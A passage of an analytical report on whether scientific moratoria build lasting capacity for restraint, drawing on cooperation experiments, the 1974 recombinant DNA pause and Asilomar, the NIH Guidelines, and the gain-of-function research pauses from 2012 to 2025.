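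A better explanation is that people draw different conclusions about why others cooperated. Their trust can survive the end of a rule if they credit the others' goodwill, but they have no reason to expect further cooperation if they credit the rule. Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet found signs of this in *Learning to cooperate in the shadow of the law* (2024), when they reanalysed their data from 46 students and staff at the École Polytechnique near Paris and included the early matches. They report that early in the session, a past fine lowered cooperation. Players were still learning how cooperative the others were, and they could learn little from a partner who cooperated under threat of a fine. Meeting a cooperator raised later cooperation by 10% if that match had no fine but by only 5% if it had one, both compared with meeting a defector in a match without a fine.

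So the same fines did harm while people were getting to know the group and some good afterwards. This fits Mulder's finding that penalties damaged cooperation where trust was high, because in such a group they conceal real goodwill. It may also explain Engl's more positive result. Players there could see in every round what everyone gave in the game the rule did not cover, so the rule never hid who was willing to contribute. The evidence for this explanation is thin, though, because it comes from one set of 46 people, and to separate learning from the after-effects of good treatment the researchers had to assume that those after-effects fade quickly.

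Who makes the rule may also matter. In the model in *The Signalling Power of Sanctions in Collective Action Problems* (van der Weele, 2007), the government knows more than the players do about how many of them are selfish. When it introduces penalties, the players infer that many of them are selfish, and they trust each other less. Members of a profession could draw the same inference from a pause that a government imposes, but would be more likely to draw the opposite one from a pause that the profession calls for itself.

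Distrust can help an institution survive. *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system* (Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues, 2005) found that people who already had a system of penalties supported it strongly whatever feedback they received, and were more pessimistic about what the group could achieve. A regulator that outlasts a moratorium could therefore owe some of its support to distrust that its existence has created. That would be a kind of lasting capacity, but a poor basis for any later restraint that the regulator had no power to enforce.

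### Not knowing where the danger begins

All these players knew exactly what the consequences of defection would be, which nobody knows in a precautionary moratorium. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied groups that had to make costly contributions to avoid a catastrophe, which would occur if they fell short of a threshold. When players knew the threshold, collective action to avoid the catastrophe was virtually assured. Cooperation collapsed when they were uncertain where the threshold lay, but uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made no real difference.

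An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose ten players would each lose 20 in a catastrophe, and a player gives up 1 for each unit of restraint they provide. If everyone knows the threshold and the group is one unit short, any player gains by giving up 1 to avoid losing 20. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of 100 units. One more unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 2 to the group but only 0.2 to the player who provides it. Each player would rather leave it to the others, so they are back in a prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, a player gains by providing another unit only if the range is narrower than 20 units.

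Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested whether such a dividing line exists in practice and found that behaviour differed sharply on either side of it. In experiments of this kind, players who face an uncertain threshold tend to pledge less than they propose and contribute less than they pledge, which is a reason to be wary of declarations. Barrett told the climate news organisation Climate Central that uncertainty about the threshold would have to fall almost to zero before countries lost the incentive to do too little, and that climate science could not achieve this.

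These experiments concern a single danger, so they provide no direct evidence about a second pause. They do suggest that research done during a pause would greatly help participants to keep holding back if it showed where the danger lies, for example by identifying which experiments could start an outbreak. A more precise estimate of how many people an outbreak might kill would probably help less.

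### False alarms

Weather forecasters raise false alarms so often that researchers can measure the consequences. Simmons and Sutter (2009) note in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* that theory and intuition both predict a weaker response to warnings after false alarms, but that earlier researchers had found little evidence of one. They compared American tornadoes from 1986 onwards across areas that differed in the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people and injured between 14% and 32% more, depending on how they measured the local share.

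Simmons and Sutter studied people facing real danger rather than participants playing for small sums. But they observed casualties, not decisions to take shelter, and places with many false alarms may differ from other places in ways that the regression does not control for.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment that sacrificed realism for control. For each of a series of nights, participants used a temperature forecast and advice from a computer program to decide whether to salt a town's roads or risk ice. The experimenters varied how often the advice proved unnecessary. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, 354 people took part, the false alarms had a significant but moderate effect, and warnings worked best when they included a probability.

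Scientists and officials who call for a moratorium would do well to state the odds, even when low odds make the call less persuasive. Beyond that, the comparison with weather warnings is less reliable. Everyone can see within hours whether a tornado warning was right, but people may argue for decades about whether a paused experiment was dangerous. That could reduce the damage from a false alarm, because those who raised it need never admit that it was false. But a household can judge a forecaster on many past warnings, while a government may have only one earlier moratorium to judge by, so one that ended badly could count for a lot.

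Sheltering from a tornado that never arrives also wastes only part of an afternoon, so households have far less reason to resist the next warning than people who lost out from a moratorium have to resist another.

### From players to institutions

In experiments that randomly assigned players' past experience, that experience caused the differences in their later behavior. Archival research on real pauses cannot establish causation as firmly. The results are therefore good evidence that restraint can carry over between people, but does not always do so.

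These experiments are weak evidence about how much cooperation would carry over between organisations. Galbiati's participants took home about €12 each in total, and nobody knows whether the same people would pass on a kindness if it meant giving up a patent. Such reciprocity is easier to imagine among scientists who meet at conferences and review each other's papers than in a defence ministry or a board of directors with duties to shareholders. After every round, players also learned what their partners had done, which rival states may never learn about each other.

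Organisations also have some advantages over students. The games were anonymous, whereas a laboratory that breaks a pause under its own name risks its reputation. The weak-link game suggests that a precedent can survive staff turnover, since newcomers cooperated after only being told what had happened before they joined.

None of these researchers combined a false alarm with a problem of joint restraint, the situation that matters most here. Such an experiment would not be difficult to run. Groups would hold back from a profitable activity because of a warning. Half would then learn that the danger had been real and half that it had not, before all of them heard a warning about something else.

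## Recombinant DNA: a pause that became a standing system of review

Of the four technologies, recombinant DNA best supports the view that moratoria build lasting capacity for coordinated restraint. Scientists paused certain experiments for seven months in 1974 and 1975, and the review system that followed still operates half a century later, although the danger turned out to be slight. It is less clear how much of that system the pause produced.

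### The letter of July 1974

In June 1971 Robert Pollack, an instructor at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, SV40, into *E. coli*. The virus causes cancer in hamster cells, and the bacterium lives in the human gut, so Pollack feared that the combination might cause cancer in people. He and a colleague drafted a warning to two journals but never sent it, as Pollack and Cobb (2022) recount in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* Berg discussed the hazards with other scientists and gave up the experiment.

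Berg's decision bound nobody else. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) showed an easy way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. They used plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome. Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* reports that scientists who heard about the work at a conference that June agreed that the risks needed attention, and that the conference's two chairs wrote to the National Academy of Sciences. The academy set up a committee under Berg. Meanwhile, other laboratories were asking for plasmids. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of them wanted to do the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, and that he was "really shocked".

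In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- **Type 1** was the making of new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those strains did not already have. It also covered plasmids that combined resistances to medically useful antibiotics, unless the same combination already existed in nature.
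- **Type 2** was the joining of DNA from animal viruses, cancer-causing or not, to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself.

The committee warned researchers not to join animal DNA to plasmids lightly, because many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses, but it did not ask them to stop. It asked the director of NIH to consider setting up an advisory committee to test the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. The signatories admitted that they were relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen as a result. The pause was to last until people had tried to evaluate the hazards and reached "some resolution" of the open questions. This condition was vague, and in practice the date of the meeting served as the deadline.

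### How far scientists kept the pause

In *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2015) concludes that everybody kept to the moratorium, including the scientists who disagreed with it. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this means only that no breach came to light. Still, a breach would have been hard to hide for long. Few people could do the work, most of them knew each other, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach. Newcomers also had to ask colleagues for plasmids, which is how Berg had learned of their plans.

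The pause was also easy to observe. It covered a small part of a new field, and scientists eager to go ahead had to wait only until February. Their full compliance is therefore weak evidence of how they would have behaved during a long or open-ended pause. Cohen and Boyer gave up more than most, since they signed a letter restricting the use of their own method, as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) notes. Nevertheless, Stanford applied for a patent on the method that November, while the pause was still in force.

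### Asilomar: matching containment to risk

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24 February 1975. Most were American scientists, but companies and government agencies sent representatives and 16 journalists attended, according to Cobb's *Money and murder* (2025). The participants had to decide whether to end the pause and, if so, on what terms. The organisers doubted until the last moment that they would get any agreement. Alexander Capron, one of the few lawyers there, recalled in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that the scientists were mostly excited about the work they could do. The lawyers warned them that less sympathetic people would take the lead on safety if scientists did not.

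The scientists had been arguing over whether recombinant DNA was dangerous, a question nobody could answer. The organisers decided to sort experiments by likely risk and require precautions to match. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of containment and a separate group of experiments that nobody should do yet.

| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Typical experiments |
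|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Cloning DNA from cold-blooded animals in the safest available bacteria |
| Moderate | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria | Cloning DNA from mammals, birds or animal viruses |
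| High | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, bacteria proven unable to spread | The more dangerous experiments with disease-causing organisms |
| Too high for any existing precautions | Deferral | Cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or DNA containing toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of a culture that could make harmful products |

The most original precaution was to use bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that a spill would, in theory, do no harm. Researchers would share these bacteria and plasmids with anyone who needed them. The participants also agreed to start with strict standards and revise them as evidence came in, and they acknowledged that many of the hazards might prove smaller than they suspected.

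This arrangement let the scientists lift most of the pause without first settling their disagreement. Even so, James Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against the final statement. Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter seven months earlier and now regretted it. The National Academy approved the statement in May, and Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) published it in *Science* as *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*.

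### From a statement to a condition of funding

NIH had set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in October 1974, less than three months after the letter asked for one. The committee first met the day after Asilomar ended. In June 1976 NIH issued its Guidelines, which turned the conference's levels of containment into detailed rules and made compliance a condition of its grants. Institutions had to set up local committees, now called institutional biosafety committees, to check facilities and proposed experiments. The riskiest or most unusual proposals then went on to the RAC and the NIH director.

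The letter led directly to the advisory committee, so without the letter the system would probably have come later or taken a different form. But the signatories could have asked for a committee without asking anyone to stop work. The pause probably put added pressure on scientists, even the sceptics, to agree on rules. Those with experiments waiting could not let the discussion drag on, because if Asilomar failed, they would have had to either stay idle or publicly defy the pause.

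Other countries built similar systems. The British government appointed a working party under the botanist Lord Ashby within days of the letter, and it reported in January 1975, a month before Asilomar. A second working party led to the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, which began work at the end of 1976. Its members included scientists, managers, trade unionists and people appointed to represent the public. From 1978, British safety law required every laboratory to notify the authorities of genetic manipulation work, including commercial laboratories, which the American Guidelines did not bind. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (2025) describes the standing advisory committee on recombinant DNA that the European Molecular Biology Organization ran from 1975 to 1980.

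The British group later adopted the biologist Sydney Brenner's suggestion to grade experiments by how likely a foreign gene was to reach a person, how likely it was to work in the body, and how much damage its product would do. An experiment could qualify for lighter precautions if any one of the three was very low. The American Guidelines relied more on the type of organism the DNA came from, although a mouse gene is not dangerous merely because it comes from a mammal.

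### Cambridge and Congress

The public argument continued after NIH issued the Guidelines. In the summer of 1976 Harvard planned a moderate-risk laboratory, and Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, objected. The city council suspended the riskier experiments within the city and referred the question to a review board of mostly non-scientists. After months of hearings, the board recommended in January 1977 that the work go ahead with a few safeguards beyond those NIH required, and the city made the rules binding on everyone. Although scientists had feared that laypeople would shut the field down, the board heard both sides and reached much the same conclusion as the participants at Asilomar.

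Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills over the next two years. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent national commission to regulate the research, while Representative Paul Rogers preferred to leave it with the health department. Supporters of legislation disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter local rules like those in Cambridge. Scientists lobbied hard and presented new evidence that the danger was smaller than they had thought. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill in late 1977, and none of the others became law.

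The failure of the bills left NIH able to loosen its rules by publishing a notice, whereas loosening a statute would have required another act of Congress. It also left the government without general power over private laboratories. Grace reports that companies followed the Guidelines voluntarily, and several asked the RAC for permission to exceed the ten-litre limit. They had good reasons, including fear of lawsuits and of new bills, but those reasons could have disappeared.

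### Breaches and the response to them

The best-known early breach came from a race to clone the gene for insulin. At UCSF, Axel Ullrich put the rat insulin gene into a plasmid that the RAC had approved in January 1977. The rules also required the NIH director to certify the plasmid, and he had not yet done so. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, put the rat growth hormone gene into the same plasmid. Ullrich learned of the mistake on 1 March and destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. The group repeated the work with a certified plasmid and announced its success in May.

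The public heard about the breach only in the autumn. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists in the field were asking how the Californians had finished so quickly when a Harvard group working under the same rules was taking much longer. A Senate subcommittee questioned the UCSF scientists in November. By then NIH had certified the plasmid, which later became one of the most widely used in biology, so the breach had created no extra hazard.

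This was a mild test of the system, and the result was mixed. The researchers gave up valuable material when they found they had broken the rules, which suggests they took the rules seriously. But it took suspicious rivals and journalists to expose the violation, and NIH did not cut off the university's funding. Rivals make good monitors in a race to publish because each group knows roughly how long the work should take. They would be less useful against a laboratory that did not intend to publish.

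NIH was harsher with Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles. In 1980 he used cells carrying recombinant DNA to treat two patients with a serious blood disorder, one in Israel and one in Italy, without approval from his own university's review board. He had to resign as head of his division, and NIH withdrew some of his grants and put his other work under special supervision. The penalty worked even though he had treated the patients abroad, because he depended on American public money.

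### Why NIH relaxed the rules

NIH eased the Guidelines substantially in revisions that took effect in January 1979, and again several times in the early 1980s. Several kinds of evidence had suggested that the danger was lower than first estimated.

The first concerned the bacterium that nearly all researchers used, a strain of *E. coli* called K-12 that had lived in laboratories since the 1920s. Specialists in infectious disease, few of whom had been at Asilomar, met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 and agreed that researchers were very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic germ by accident. It colonises the human gut poorly and lacks many separate traits that a successful pathogen needs. Some participants still wanted more research on whether K-12 could pass its new genes to hardier gut bacteria.

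Biologists also discovered in 1977 that animal and plant genes contain stretches that the cell must cut out before it can use the gene's instructions. Bacteria cannot do this, so most animal genes would not work in them unless a scientist deliberately altered the genes first. That made an accidental hazard from random pieces of animal DNA less plausible. And as Grace notes, DNA turned out to move often between different organisms in nature, so the new combinations were less novel than they had seemed.

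Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH ran the most direct test in a maximum-containment laboratory. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice and can give them tumours, into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. The bacteria did not infect the mice, whereas tiny doses of the virus did. Some forms of the recombinant DNA could cause infection when injected directly, but they were far less infectious than the virus. The experiment was close to the Type 2 experiment that the Berg letter had asked everyone to defer.

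The scientists obtained almost all of this evidence in the four years after the pause, while research continued under precautions. The moratorium gave them time to design those precautions, and the graded rules then let them learn without exposing the public to the full risk, if there was one. This order matters for anyone who sees a pause as a way out of the Collingridge dilemma, because seven months was long enough to write provisional rules but far too short to find out whether the danger was real.

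The precautions never had to work against a dangerous organism, and Grace writes that one of them, the use of specially disabled bacteria, was weaker than its designers believed. She also points out that halving the chance of an escape helps much less if a single escape would be a catastrophe. If dangerous organisms got out about once a month, halving the chance would delay the disaster by only about another month. The scientists managed a false alarm well, but nobody knows how well they would have managed a real danger. People still dispute whether they should have known in 1975 that the risk was small.

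### Why the system survived the alarm

By 1981 the danger that had led to the RAC's creation had faded, and David Baltimore, an organiser of Asilomar, and another prominent biologist proposed making the Guidelines voluntary. In early 1982 the RAC chose to simplify the rules but keep them compulsory. Many scientists and companies preferred a light national system to the local ordinances that might have replaced it.

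The system also imposed little burden, and the burden shrank over time. NIH moved most decisions to the local committees, which checked routine experiments as part of ordinary grant administration. If the rules had stayed as strict as they were in 1976, scientists would have had much more reason to get rid of them. The 1978 revision also brought more outsiders onto the national and local committees, which partly answered the complaint that scientists were policing themselves. And new uses for recombinant DNA kept giving the committees something to review.

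The Guidelines still restrict a narrower version of the original letter's Type 1 experiments. A researcher needs the NIH director's approval to give a microbe a drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally, if the resistance could make a disease harder to treat.

### Gene therapy and the committee's decline

In the early 1980s doctors began to plan treatments that would insert working genes into patients. A presidential commission recommended in 1982 that the government oversee such work, and the RAC took on the task. In 1985 it published questions that applicants had to answer about the science and about how patients would be chosen and give consent. It discussed proposals in open meetings, and the first treatment it approved took place in 1990. The committee also declined, for the time being, to consider inheritable changes.

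The committee that the pause left behind already had members, procedures and a public record. It reused them to extend its review from laboratory accidents to the ethics of treating patients, which Asilomar had left out.

In 1997 NIH took away the RAC's power to approve individual trials but kept its public discussions of new ones. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, was also reviewing the trials, and researchers had complained about the duplication. In 1999 an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. NIH then found that researchers using the same kind of virus had not promptly reported most of the serious adverse events in their trials, although the Guidelines required it.

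That scandal brought more oversight for a time, but the duplication remained. NIH (2018) proposed to confine the Guidelines to biosafety, and in 2019 NIH stopped requiring researchers to register gene therapy trials with it, arguing that other rules already covered them. A new body with a wider remit replaced the RAC, advising on emerging biotechnologies but not reviewing individual trials. By then the FDA had long experience with gene therapy, so patients did not necessarily lose protection. But the government had closed the only forum where a standing committee publicly debated each new kind of trial.

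### The draft policy of 2026

NIH may soon withdraw the Guidelines too. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, contains a draft policy that would replace them with rules for all biohazards in laboratory research. NIH had planned to publish the final version in the autumn, according to its *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* slides (2026). Comments closed on 19 October, and in late November Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a bulletin for its researchers, still listed the draft as under consideration. The Guidelines therefore remain in force. The final policy will take effect six months after NIH publishes it.

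The draft would mainly change what triggers a review. Since 1976 the trigger has been the joining of DNA, so the Guidelines covered a laboratory making a harmless modified bacterium but might not cover one growing an unmodified human pathogen (though other safety rules might). The draft would cover natural disease-causing microbes, toxins and prions as well as modified organisms, if they pose a known or potential risk to human health. It would no longer cover genetically modified plants.

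The draft would tighten some rules and loosen others, according to a comparison NIH (2026) issued with it. At present, a full local committee must review every proposal that needs its approval. Under the draft, one member could approve certain low-risk experiments. Institutions would no longer report minor accidents to NIH, but they would have to post all incident reports on a public website, including those they now handle internally.

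The draft would apply to all covered research at any institution that receives NIH money, regardless of who funds the project. It would still not cover private laboratories without NIH funding, and NIH asked for ideas on how to encourage them to comply voluntarily. In fifty years the system has never extended much beyond institutions that depend on NIH funding.

### A model, or a narrowing of the agenda

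Berg thought the scientists had earned public trust by drawing attention to the dangers of their own work. On this reading, Asilomar is a model of responsible science because the people who understood the technique spoke up before anyone was hurt, paused experiments, and accepted rules that they loosened as they learned more.

Critics object that the organisers deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans from discussion. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, complained that participants concentrated on the hazards of experiments they wanted to do and neglected commercial uses. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) reports a wider argument by Ben Hurlbut, a historian of science, that the Asilomar model gets democracy wrong because it lets the people who develop a technology define what the public may worry about. Citizens can respond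 to the experts' judgement of safety, but they have no say in whether they want the technology or who should profit from it. Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and society, have called for new global institutions that would bring in more diverse views.

Both sides agree that the narrow agenda made agreement possible, but they dispute its drawbacks. Berg credited the conference's success to its focus on plausible risks that technical experts could deal with. The critics' argument is strong when applied to the 1975 meeting, where no public interest groups took part, but weaker when applied to the review system that grew out of it, which by the 1980s had lay members and discussed the ethics of gene therapy in public. However, outsiders were included because Cambridge and Congress applied pressure, not because the scientists at Asilomar had planned for them.

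The Cambridge review board also undermines the scientists' best excuse for limiting participation, which was that including more people would have wrecked the agreement. The board was a group of laypeople who studied the question and let the research continue, which suggests that wider participation need not have had that effect. But one city is limited evidence, and its board was considering laboratory safety, the same narrow question as Asilomar. Arguments about values might have gone differently. When many of the original organisers met again in 2000, the participants concluded that the Asilomar model no longer fitted, because opinions on biotechnology had polarised and commercial interests had made scientists less credible as their own regulators.

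Berg came to share some of these doubts. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* discusses his 2008 essay for *Nature*, in which he was sceptical that such a conference could happen again because he thought economic self-interest and conflicts over religion and ethics now divided people too deeply to reach a consensus. Michael Imperiale, a biologist at the University of Michigan, gave Michigan Public a more practical reason. Very few people could do the work in 1975, but the tools are now cheap and widespread.

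The fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 fits their expectations. It was more representative than the 1975 meeting but much less effective. The organisers invited about 300 people, many of them young, from a wider range of countries and professions, and did not seek a single agreed statement. Participants spent three months drafting and endorsing separate appeals, and Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that 27 of them passed the threshold of endorsement by at least 10% of attendees. The appeals cover subjects that the first conference avoided, such as biological weapons and the release of engineered organisms into the environment. But no funder had promised to turn them into rules, and support from one attendee in ten does not show that the others would abide by an appeal.

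### The five questions

**Did rules or bodies last?** Yes, local biosafety committees still meet at American research institutions and can still stop an experiment, although the national committee (the RAC) lost its power to refuse approval in 1997 and ceased to exist in 2019.

Breaches have been only partly visible. Nobody monitored the original pause. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, institutions must now report violations and significant accidents within 30 days, and some exposures immediately. Since June 2025 they have also had to publish the minutes of their committee meetings. These rules rely on laboratories to report themselves, which the gene therapy researchers failed to do before 1999.

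Researchers who broke the rules usually faced consequences, though the severity varied. Cline lost grants, while the UCSF group lost some bacteria and faced an uncomfortable Senate hearing.

The evidence on whether trust grew is poor, and nobody measured trust before and after. Scientists kept to the pause and then mostly followed the Guidelines, so they had reason to trust each other. Berg believed that openness won over the public, but he was a participant, and the fights in Cambridge and Congress broke out soon after Asilomar.

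NIH has since used the review system left by the pause to deal with new risks within biology. Besides gene therapy, the RAC reviewed the first proposals to release engineered bacteria outdoors in the early 1980s. But a federal court halted one trial in 1984 because NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects, and other agencies soon took over most reviews of outdoor releases. NIH (2024) amended the Guidelines to cover laboratory research on gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. Local committees have had to assess that research since September 2024.

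In nearly all these cases the committees were setting the conditions under which work could go ahead safely, so the institutions that grew out of the 1974 pause have had very little practice at calling another halt. The main example of the RAC holding back a whole line of research is its refusal to consider inheritable changes, which it never had to defend against a serious application.

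## Gain-of-function research: repeated pauses under changing rules

Gain-of-function research is the closest thing to a direct test of whether one pause makes the next easier, because scientists or the US government have halted parts of it three times since 2012.

| Start | Who called the pause | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | 39 influenza researchers | Work making H5N1 bird flu spread more easily among mammals | One year (planned as 60 days) |
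| October 2014 | The White House | Federal funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible | 38 months |
| May 2025 | President Trump | Federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research on any infectious agent or toxin | Still in force in late November 2026 |

### The researchers' pause of 2012

In 2011 two groups of virologists, one under Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other under Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble ours. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it seldom spread between people. *High Risk Research* (2026), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the main argument for the experiments is that they identified the kinds of mutation that might let H5N1 start spreading among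 people naturally. Critics feared that an altered virus would escape or that someone would copy it.

In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal advisory committee, asked the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the work. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days so that they could explain the benefits and governments could review their policies. They extended the pause after a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February. The NSABB changed its mind after seeing revised versions of both papers, so the journals had published them in full by June.

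The researchers ended the pause in January 2013, but only for countries that had set terms for resuming the work. US-funded researchers had to wait until February, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, introduced a special review for H5N1 proposals. NIH also added containment standards for these viruses to its recombinant DNA guidelines.

There were no known breaches of the 2012 pause. As in 1974, few laboratories could do the work and their heads knew each other. But the influenza researchers held no equivalent of the Asilomar conference to write common rules. They left that to governments, whose rules differed.

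Some of the practices developed for H5N1 research soon proved useful again. When another bird flu, H7N9, began killing people in China in 2013, Fouchier, Kawaoka and others announced which gain-of-function experiments they planned to do, and HHS extended its H5N1 review to the new virus. The practices carried over within months, though only from one bird flu to another.

### The funding pause of 2014

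In the summer of 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and the agency disclosed that it had shipped flu samples contaminated with H5N1. Forgotten vials of smallpox also turned up in a storeroom on the NIH campus. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they made it harder to argue that the best laboratories don't make mistakes. In July, a group that included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called for scientists to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens pending a proper risk assessment. Some virologists formed a rival group to defend the work.

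The White House announced its pause in October. It withheld new funding, asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily, and encouraged privately funded researchers to do the same. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the MERS researchers had been trying to develop mice that could catch the disease so that they could test treatments. The exemptions show that NIH could correct an overbroad pause, but also that the government had set the pause's scope before it knew which projects it would cover.

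The government could turn to the NSABB for advice, as it had in 2011, but the board had not met for almost two years, and NIH had replaced eleven of its members that summer. The 2013 review covered only two kinds of bird flu, so it did little to help with a dispute that now included coronaviruses.

### Three years of assessing the risk

The 2014 pause, unlike the one in 1974, lasted long enough for a proper attempt to find out how dangerous the research was. The NSABB oversaw a risk-benefit assessment of more than a thousand pages by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and the National Academies held two public symposia.

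Experts disagreed widely about the risk. In 2014 Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied that, given his laboratory's precautions, an infection that spread to others should happen less than once in 33 billion years. Gryphon mostly compared the risks of altered viruses with those of natural ones, because records of accidents and human error were too poor to support estimates of absolute probability.

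The NSABB reported in May 2016 that most gain-of-function research needed no extra oversight. It proposed calling the small part that did "gain-of-function research of concern." GAO describes this as work that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. The White House issued guidance on this basis in January 2017, and HHS adopted a review framework in December. NIH then lifted the pause, and The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported that proposals to make viruses more dangerous would now go through extra review.

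The pause produced a procedure for making decisions, but it did not settle how likely a disaster was. Experiments on uncertain thresholds suggest that people find restraint easiest when they know where the danger begins. The NSABB could only define a threshold for extra scrutiny, and reviewers still had to predict which experiments would cross it.

### What P3CO reviewed

The new framework was called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO). Staff at a funding agency such as NIH identified proposals they reasonably expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. They sent these to an HHS committee, which weighed the risks, the benefits and the researchers' ability to work safely before advising the agency. Surveillance and vaccine development were largely exempt.

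By early 2023 the committee had reviewed only three projects. The number may have been low because few scientists still wanted to do such work or seek funding for it. It may also have been low because the committee saw only what the funding agencies sent, and an agency that liked a project had little reason to put it in the riskiest category. In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS standardize its terms and tell the public more about who sat on the committee and how it applied its criteria. GAO reports that HHS had done neither by December 2025, though it and other departments had carried out all but nine of GAO's 58 recommendations on pathogen safety over the previous decade.

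The secrecy was especially damaging. After publicly halting this research for three years, the government let some of it resume without an announcement. HHS approved new work by Fouchier and Kawaoka in 2018, and the public learned of it only when *Science* reported it in February 2019. Lipsitch and Inglesby protested that the government had said nothing about its reasons.

The best-known dispute over compliance concerns EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016, NIH decided that the funding pause did not cover some of EcoHealth's planned work, but told the group to stop and report if an altered virus grew much better than the original. NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had included the result in a 2018 report. The HHS inspector general found in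 2023 that NIH itself had monitored the grant poorly. HHS suspended EcoHealth's funding in May 2024 and, in January 2025, barred it from receiving federal money for five years.

By then, the unresolved dispute over the origin of COVID-19 had turned a disagreement among specialists about gain-of-function research into a partisan one. Some people think the virus came from a laboratory, while others think the evidence points to infected animals. NIH has said that the viruses EcoHealth's partners studied under its grant were too distantly related to have become the pandemic virus.

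### A policy replaced as it took effect

In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published a policy that merged P3CO with the separate rules for dual-use research (research that others could misuse to cause harm). Category 1 covered dual-use research on certain agents, and Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Under NIH's plan for applying the policy, researchers would identify possible cases and institutional review entities would judge them. *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) states that NIH would also have refused to fund such work in seven countries, including China and Russia.

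Institutions had a year to prepare for the policy to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that required OSTP to revise or replace it. In its *Implementation Update* two days later, NIH rescinded its plan and stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research.

NIH announced the terms of the new pause in June 2025. According to the University of Maine's copy of the notice, NIH would end support for such work in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest. Institutions had until the end of the month to search their projects for such work. NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a translated *Science* article reprinted by the Chinese website 虎嗅网. Scientists do not usually consider tuberculosis a likely cause of a sudden pandemic,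 because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics. Other suspended projects involved no pathogens and examined the antibodies people make against deadly viruses.

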